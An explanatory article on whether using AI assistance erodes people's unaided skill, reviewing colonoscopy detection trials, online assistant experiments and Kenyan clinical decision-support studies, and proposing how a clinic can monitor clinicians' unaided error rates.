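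The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't show how many the endoscopist missed, because nobody knows how many patients had one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have adenomas, and the endoscopist finds adenomas in 300 of them. The detection rate is 30%, and 100 patients go home with undetected adenomas. If 500 patients had adenomas, the rate would still be 30%, but 200 would go home with them undetected. To count misses directly, researchers have to examine the same patient twice in succession. Spadaccini and colleagues report that in studies that did so, endoscopists missed 26% of adenomas. The detection rate is also the same whether the endoscopist finds one of a patient's three adenomas or all three, and it doesn't count harmless tissue removed unnecessarily.

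An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate can change because the patients are different. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, analysed 17,604 colonoscopies at a Chinese hospital. The odds of finding an adenoma were about half as high in women as in men, and rose by roughly 70% with every ten years of age.

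If two groups of patients are alike, however, the same share of each group has adenomas, so the difference between their detection rates measures a difference in errors. The comparison of error rates in the Dane County bail experiment relies on the same reasoning.

Some misses matter much more than others. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a Danish trial in which the detection rate was 59.1% with software and 46.6% without it. But 90 of the 101 additional adenomas measured 5 mm or less, and such small growths rarely become cancer. A change of several points in the detection rate may therefore have little effect on how many patients get cancer.

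### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting the detection software, 100 with it and 100 after losing it. The analysis covers 5,013 procedures.

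The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas. Norway's national registry collects this figure because it does not require a pathologist. The measure leaves out the tiny growths that account for most of the software's benefit in other trials. But endoscopists judge size by eye, comparing the polyp with an instrument, so those who overestimate will get a higher rate.

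The inexperienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 31.9% of procedures before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. It looks as if they kept more than half of the gain. But they did not all do the same share of the work in each phase, as the trial's figures for individual endoscopists show:

| Inexperienced endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
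| The three with the lowest initial rates | 74 of 299 (24.7%) | 79 of 251 (31.5%) | 10 of 56 (17.9%) |
| The other four | 142 of 379 (37.5%) | 178 of 400 (44.5%) | 163 of 420 (38.8%) |
| All seven | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The three with the lowest initial rates performed 44% of the procedures before the software arrived and 12% after its removal, so they had little effect on the final average. If all seven had kept their initial rates, the average would still have risen to 35.8% in the last phase. The change in who did the procedures therefore explains 3.9 points of the 4.4-point rise.

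Pedersen and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each endoscopist a separate starting level. It compares phases using an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding a polyp in one phase divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no change. The odds ratio comparing after with before is 1.22 from the raw totals and 1.03 from the model (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

For someone who started at 31.9%, that interval runs from about 27% to 39%. The endoscopists may have lost five percentage points or kept almost everything they gained with the software. The trial did not detect a lasting change, but it was too small to rule one out. Some individual results are too imprecise to be useful; for example, one endoscopist performed only 14 procedures in the last phase.

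The ratio of 1.03 is also adjusted only for differences between endoscopists. The inexperienced group's patients were older in the last phase than in the first (median age 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% versus 26%). Both differences make patients more likely to have polyps, so adjusting for them would probably have lowered the ratio.

The benefit while the software was on is better established. The odds ratio for the second phase compared with the first was 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for patients, and the figures in both rows of the table rose by about seven points. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because a gain from practice should have lasted into the third phase.

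The trial had no group that worked without the software throughout. The inexperienced endoscopists' procedures in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first. If people normally improve over that time, performing no better at the end would mean that the software had held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, and they cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies, so any such loss may be small.

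The experienced endoscopists found a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before they used the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. They had no measurable gain from the software to keep. Their odds ratio for after against before was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which does not rule out a modest decline.

### The Polish study and the trainees

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without detection software before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the software in some colonoscopies and not in others. In the colonoscopies without it, the share of patients in whom the 19 endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026),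 a review of AI and clinical reasoning. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the 6.0-point fall, and an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

If the patients were alike in both periods, 60 more per 1,000 had adenomas but went home with none detected. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that relying too much on AI was part of the cause. The study cannot confirm this because it had no centres without the software for comparison, and anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. It also cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. An endoscopist who usually has the software may search less carefully without it, yet still be able to search as well as ever.

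The two studies also tested people at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur during use and fade afterwards. That would explain why the results differ, but the difference may also be due to chance. The interval for the experienced Norwegians overlaps with the Polish one, and the true odds ratio could be about 0.8 in both places.

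The difference in timing affects which figures apply. The Polish figures are more relevant to a hospital planning for an outage, because its doctors will lose the software for a day in the middle of regular use. The Norwegian figures are a better guide for an endoscopist moving to a clinic without such software.

Trainees raise a different question, because they have no existing skill to lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the first 1,000 procedures that each of six endoscopists from one centre performed without detection software after training. The three who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the other three in 30.3%. The software-trained endoscopists also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, which suggests that checking the software's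 many alerts had taught them to look more thoroughly.

The published interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent, without accounting for there being only six endoscopists. If endoscopists' true detection rates have a standard deviation of five points, two groups of three will often differ by four points or more by chance. The six were not randomly assigned, they had various mentors, and the study has no record of their detection rates during training. The difference is a reason to run a trial with more trainees, but it is weak evidence that the three who used the software learned anything from it.

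| Study | Unaided baseline | System gone at the retest | Comparison group | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, inexperienced | Yes | Yes | None | No clear change |
| Norway, experienced | Yes | Yes | None | No clear change |
| Poland | Yes | No, still in use for other patients | None | 6.0 points lower |
| Trainees | None | Yes | Yes, but not random | 5.3 points higher |

The Norwegian trial comes closest to a full withdrawal test, but none of the studies has a randomised comparison group. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of the software, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues say that detection without the software held steady over three years in that study, but they point out that endoscopists also had time to improve for other reasons over such a long period.

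Nobody has done better yet because the trial would have to be so large. By a rough calculation, it would need about 30 endoscopists in each group and 24,000 unaided colonoscopies in all to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five points. This assumes that each endoscopist performs 200 unaided colonoscopies before the period of use and 200 after it, and that true changes in detection vary between endoscopists with a standard deviation of five points.

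### Fractions and reading without the assistant

Laboratory experiments can randomise hundreds of people, but they last minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and about half had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that lost the assistant solved 57% of them, and the group that never had it solved 74%.

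Uneven exclusions could explain this entire gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They excluded only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant, but 43 of the 163 without it. These counts include a few people who failed an attention check. The group without the assistant had so lost many of its weakest members. If everyone excluded would have scored zero on the final problems, the averages for all the original participants would be about 55% with the assistant and 54% without it. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how little the first experiment can establish.

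The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected the mistake. Everyone first solved three easy problems alone, and the researchers used only these and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The group without the assistant had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the assistant. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 12. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the figures were 78% and 85%.

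The sidebar of examples means the screen changes equally for both groups, but losing three worked examples is less of a shock than losing an assistant that answers everything. The researchers tested people immediately, so the six-point gap may include some surprise or annoyance that would have passed by the next day. One of the three test problems was also identical to an earlier one, which people without the assistant had already had to solve themselves. Part of the gap may therefore come from remembering that problem rather than from a general skill with fractions.

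Some of the people who did worse had stopped trying. They could skip a problem, which counted as wrong, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a clinician with a patient in the room. In the first experiment, people who had been given the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%, so skipping could account for up to nine points of the 17-point difference. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

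The third experiment tested reading comprehension. One group had the assistant for the first five questions, and neither group had it for the last three. The group that had started with the assistant got 76% of the last three questions right, compared with 89% for the other group. The effect is therefore not limited to arithmetic, though this experiment was the smallest, with 168 people in the analysis.

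### Why performance with help is a poor forecast

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested people before, during and after a period when some could get help. Participants used a set of clues to put six objects in the right order. During the middle 20 minutes, two groups could pay a small part of their bonus to have a simulated AI reveal the correct place of one object, with one group charged more than the other. A third group had no help. The analysis covers 124 people.

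The researchers measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute, and used each person's rate in the middle period to predict their rate in the final one. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was 0.22 objects per minute higher than the 3.42 they achieved. For people who had not, it was 0.15 too low. A manager who uses the clinician's team error rate to estimate the current unaided rate makes a similar mistake.

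The randomised comparison is less conclusive. All three groups improved, by 1.95 objects per minute without help, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. Those with cheap help seem to have learned least, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Accuracy in the final period was about the same in all three groups, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. An evaluator who counted only errors would have missed this difference. In a clinic, the same loss might show up as longer consultations, or as more errors when doctors are short of time.

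### Which ways of using an assistant go with better results later

In the puzzle experiment, how often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent longer thinking before they asked tended to improve more, though the 95% interval barely excluded zero (coefficient 0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246). Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes and then asks for one object has practised more than someone who asks at once.

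The second fractions experiment had similar results. Among the people with the assistant, the 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had an assistant (77%). The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89%.

People who ignored the assistant had worked alone, as the comparison group had, yet they scored 12 points higher. The two groups must have differed in ability or determination, even though the easy problems at the start had shown no significant difference. People who asked for answers may likewise have done worse partly because they were less able or determined to begin with.

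Li and colleagues studied conversations in more detail, using positions from the board games Connect Four and Othello. Players first had an AI coach and then faced similar positions alone. In Othello, players who more often explained their reasoning to the coach did better alone (a correlation of 0.36 among 111 people), and those who more often asked for the next move did worse (−0.22). While the coach was available, however, those who asked for moves more often did better (0.38), so judging players by their coached games would have meant encouraging the wrong habit.

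Playing alone, the coached Othello players did no better or worse on average than 100 people who had never had the coach. The difference was 0.25 discs per game on a 64-square board, with a 95% interval of −0.58 to 1.09. Yet the coached players rated their unaided play as more successful than the comparison group rated theirs. Asking staff whether a system has made them better therefore can't replace testing them.

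Li and colleagues did not tell players how to talk to the coach, so their correlations may also reflect differences between the players. Experiments that assign the form of help give better evidence about cause. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others in which an unrestricted chatbot for mathematics practice harmed secondary-school pupils' later unaided work, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. In Gajos and Mamykina's 2022 paper, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better nutrition choices but learned nothing from it, whereas people who saw only the explanation and had to reach the conclusion themselves did learn.

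## How to track the person's own skill while the system stays in use

Once clinicians use the system on every case, nobody can observe their unaided error rate. The clinic still has the old figure of 20%, but it becomes less useful every year. New patients may be harder or easier to diagnose. Some of the clinicians included in that figure will have left, and their replacements may never have done the job without the system. The supplier also updates the software, which changes how much clinicians can leave to it.

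The team's error rate may not reveal a fall in the person's skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organisation that chooses how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With a weak automated checker, the organisation detected 86.8% of errors, and its staff detected 75.0% when the checker first failed. With a strong checker, it detected 99.3%, but practice was no longer worth the cost, and its staff detected only 21.5% when the checker failed. The model's costs are invented, but a real clinic's results could improve in the same way while its staff became less able to work without the system.

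A clinic that cannot switch the system off for months at a time can still measure clinicians' own skill by recording their judgments before they see the advice, studying the cases they decide during outages, or withholding the advice from a few cases at random.

### Recording an answer before the advice appears

If clinicians enter their own answer before they see the system's recommendation, the clinic gets an unaided answer for every case without withholding advice from any patient. The records also show how often clinicians rely on the system too much or too little.

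First answers may understate what people can do unaided because, as in sequential reading studies, people may put less effort into an answer they can still change. The clinic can check for this by telling clinicians, on a few randomly chosen cases, that no advice will follow. Suppose first answers are wrong in 24% of ordinary cases but 19% of the cases without advice. Reduced effort then accounts for about five points of the ordinary error rate, and 19% is the better estimate of how often the clinicians err when working alone.

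People may also learn to write first answers that avoid alerts. Both problems affect the evidence from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the clinics, with funding from OpenAI, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record each time the clinician finished a part of it, then showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged.

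From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the tool. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March on, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits.

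Those figures describe clinicians working with the tool, whereas the evidence about their own skill comes from their first drafts. For the other half of the clinicians, the tool ran silently and stored the alerts it would have shown them. Over the study, the share of visits in which a first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

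The silent alerts make this evidence much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Penda adjusted the tool's instructions during the first month, but the same tool checked both groups, so a more lenient version would have reduced red alerts in both. The comparison cannot show that clinicians learned from the alerts themselves, though. Clinicians with the tool also had coaching from colleagues, and Penda told them how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. As in the Leeds trials, the feedback may have caused some of the improvement.

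It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in the care itself and how much was only in the notes. A missing vital sign could trigger a red alert, so a clinician who had always taken the patient's pulse but seldom recorded it could avoid the alert just by typing it in. Penda also coached clinicians to fill in the record during the visit instead of afterwards, which could make a first draft more complete. Some indirect evidence suggests that clinicians wrote their notes to avoid alerts. Ratings of the final notes by another language model, GPT-4.1, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them. Longer notes alone are a poor explanation, since notes grew by about 100 characters in the group with the tool and by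 about 90 in the other.

A red alert is also an imprecise measure of error. The physicians rated only final notes, not first drafts, and found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green signal. The share of visits whose first treatment plan drew a red alert fell by 10 to 15 points. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients. But if red and green drafts have the same error rates as red and green final notes, moving 10 to 15 visits in every 100 from red to green would prevent only about 3.5 to 5 errors, or one for every 20 to 30 patients.

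If clinicians had become careless because a check would follow, their drafts should have drawn more alerts, but they drew fewer. Carelessness was therefore at least not the main change in these eleven weeks, though it might still develop over a longer period.

Clinicians also wrote their treatment plans after the tool had commented on the patient's history, so even a first draft of the plan was partly aided. But red alerts for the history, which comes first, also became less common, so help earlier in the same visit cannot explain the whole trend. The clinicians had clearly changed their habits, and they had probably learned some medicine too. Physicians could find out how much by rating first drafts from both groups, written early and late in the study, without knowing which group or period each draft came from.

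### The later trial at Penda

A second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), tested whether the tool helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

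Six Kenyan family physicians judged the quality of care from 2,000 visit records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or used antibiotics correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than in the care, although the antibiotic comparison involved few patients.

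The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it.

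The trial's planners chose a sample size that could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The results therefore do not show whether the better-rated decisions helped patients.

The trial also did not test what clinicians could do after losing the tool. It began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool only weeks before. If they had learned something lasting from it, the two groups would have differed less, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

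### Learning from outages

An outage shows how people work without the system, and nobody has to withhold it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions about business software by text chat. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour.

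The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the normal 30% to 40% to almost 100%. Some outages affected agents who logged in after a crash but not colleagues who had logged in earlier, and others affected only the agents on one server. This comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control divide people almost at random. The agents could not prepare for an outage, and its timing had little to do with their ability or their customers' problems.

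Compared with before they had the assistant, agents finished chats 10% to 15% faster while it was working and 15% to 25% faster during outages. The gain during outages was small after one month of using the assistant and larger after three, as one would expect if agents were gradually learning from it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, adds that these agents also outperformed workers who had never used the assistant.

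The evidence for learning is encouraging but limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a short chat may have gone badly. They also warn that the outage estimates are noisy and that customers may have had different problems during outages. That might explain why chats became even shorter when the assistant was off. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed many of the suggestions in their first month. Those agents may have learned by trying the suggestions, but because they chose to follow them, they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

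During outages, a clinic should count errors rather than minutes, and it should check when the outages happen. Penda's tool became much slower when many clinicians used it at once. If a system tends to fail at the busiest times, clinicians may make more errors during outages because they are rushed. They may also put off difficult cases until the system returns, which would make their unaided error rate look too low. The clinic can account for the rush by comparing them with colleagues who still have the system in the same hour, and a record of postponed cases helps account for the delays.

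Outages also provide few cases. A clinic with 80,000 cases a year that loses the system 1% of the time gets about 800 unaided decisions. Like the Polish colonoscopy figures, results from those decisions are a better guide to how staff will perform in the next outage than to how they would perform in a month without the system.

### Withholding the advice at random

A clinic can measure a person's unaided skill by having a computer hide the system's recommendation in a random sample of cases, say 5%. The system still stores its recommendation for those cases, so the evaluator can later check whether it was right. The clinic then has the person's error rates with and without the system, from the same months and from cases that are, on average, equally hard.

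The clinic should withhold advice in only a small share of cases. If it did so in half of them, clinicians would get far more unaided practice than usual, and the result would reflect the skill of people who use the system only half the time.

Random withholding shows how well clinicians currently do alone. Like a withdrawal test without a comparison group, it doesn't show whether the system made them better or worse. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define the "skilling effect" as the difference between people who lose a system after using it on every earlier case and people who never had it. They propose measuring this effect by randomising when people start and stop using a system, with some people always having it and others never having it. A clinic that has not yet introduced its system could do this.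 Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using a system.

Detecting a modest change takes many cases. Suppose the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unaided error rate from 20% to 17%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of unaided cases it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,600

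The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the clinic withholds advice from 5% of cases, clinicians have to decide 52,000 cases in each period to produce 2,600 without advice. Detecting a larger change, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, would take only about 1,100 cases without advice in each period.

These figures treat every case as independent, but one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by assuming they needed 1.5 times as many patients, which here would raise 2,600 to about 3,900. The clinic may need fewer if the same clinicians decide the same share of cases in both periods, and more if many of them leave.

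An old baseline may also come from too few cases. The 20% in the running example comes from 1,000 cases, so no number of later cases would give the clinic an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%. About 1,200 later cases would give it that chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

Withholding advice that works also harms patients. At the rates in the running example, clinicians would make about 180 more errors in 2,600 cases without the advice than with it. In the first Penda study, a hidden alert might have prevented the lapse in three safety incidents among patients whose clinicians could not see the alerts. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. But in three incidents in the group with access to the tool, including the death of an infant, the tool had produced a warning that could have helped if the clinician had seen it and acted on it.

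Withholding advice is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Once a clinic has good evidence that it does, the clinic has to weigh the harm of testing clinicians without it against the harm of not knowing whether they have lost skill. In a clinic with 80,000 cases a year, withholding advice from 5% of them would cause about 280 extra errors annually. If the unaided error rate had risen unnoticed from 20% to 25%, and outages affected 1% of cases, the rise would cause about 40 extra errors a year during outages. Lost skill may also make clinicians worse at noticing bad advice, but withholding advice could still do more harm than the loss of skill it is meant to reveal.

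The clinic can avoid most of this harm by delaying the advice. After the clinician has recorded a decision, and before treatment starts, a colleague compares it with the hidden recommendation and steps in if necessary. The evaluator still counts the clinician's original decision. The check takes a colleague's time, and clinicians may be less careful if they know about it. Emergencies should be exempt because the delay could be dangerous, so the measured rate will not apply to them. An ethics committee should review the plan, and staff and patients should know about it.

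### A monitoring plan for the clinic

Suppose the clinic in the opening example has 20 clinicians who handle 80,000 cases a year between them, with the same average error rates as in the running example. If it delays the advice in a random 5% of cases, it gets 1,000 unaided decisions a quarter, about 50 from each clinician. For each of these cases, and for a similar number of ordinary cases, it should record:

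- the date, the clinician, the type of case and anything known in advance about its difficulty;
- the software version and the recommendation, including one the clinician did not see;
- the clinician's original and final decisions, and the time each took;
- the correct answer, from follow-up or from experts who saw neither the recommendation nor the decision.

It should also log every outage and any cases that clinicians postponed because of one.

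The clinic has already adopted the system, so the first year of delayed-advice cases has to serve as the baseline for later years. That baseline reflects any skill clinicians gained or lost before then. To look further back, the clinic could ask the same experts to judge a sample of decisions from before the system arrived.

It should calculate the error rates every quarter and test everyone on stored cases once a year. The test can include rare conditions and the kinds of cases the system handles badly, because a random 5% may contain too few of them. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 positive and 100 negative cases measures one person's *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. A rise in errors from 20% to 25% lowers *d*′ by about 0.33 if the two kinds of error are equally common. Two yearly tests could therefore miss such a change in one clinician, but the average for all 20 would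 probably show it.

The clinic should look at the unaided and team error rates together before it decides what to do:

| Unaided error rate | Team error rate | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Steady | Clinicians have lost skill, and the advice makes up for it | More unaided practice and retraining |
| Steady | Higher | The system is worse, or clinicians use it less well | Check the system-alone rate, then train clinicians in when to trust the advice |
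| Higher | Higher | Cases are harder, staff have changed or skill has fallen | Compare results on stored cases before retraining anyone |
| Lower | Steady or lower | Clinicians have learned, or cases are easier | Compare results on stored cases before crediting the clinicians |

If the baseline is 20%, an unaided error rate above 23% in any quarter should lead to an investigation. The measured rate would exceed 23% in about one quarter in 60 by chance alone, and in about nine quarters in ten if the true rate had risen to 25%. If harder cases or new staff do not explain the rise, retraining should begin.

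The clinic should start retraining before the error rate becomes unacceptable, because retraining takes time. If the clinic can accept a rate of at most 25% during an outage, the rate is rising by one percentage point a quarter, and retraining takes two quarters, it has to start retraining when the rate reaches 23%.

Decisions about individual clinicians need a stricter rule. Each clinician makes only about 200 unaided decisions a year, and with 20 clinicians, the chance that at least one will appear two standard errors worse than average by luck is more than one in three. A limit of three standard errors, or about 57 errors in 200 cases, would rarely flag someone whose skill has not changed.

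A clinician who exceeds the limit could decide cases without the system under a colleague's supervision, and return to normal work after passing a test on new stored cases. Gan and Gan report a similar rule for American nuclear reactor operators, who must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job if they work too few shifts in a quarter.
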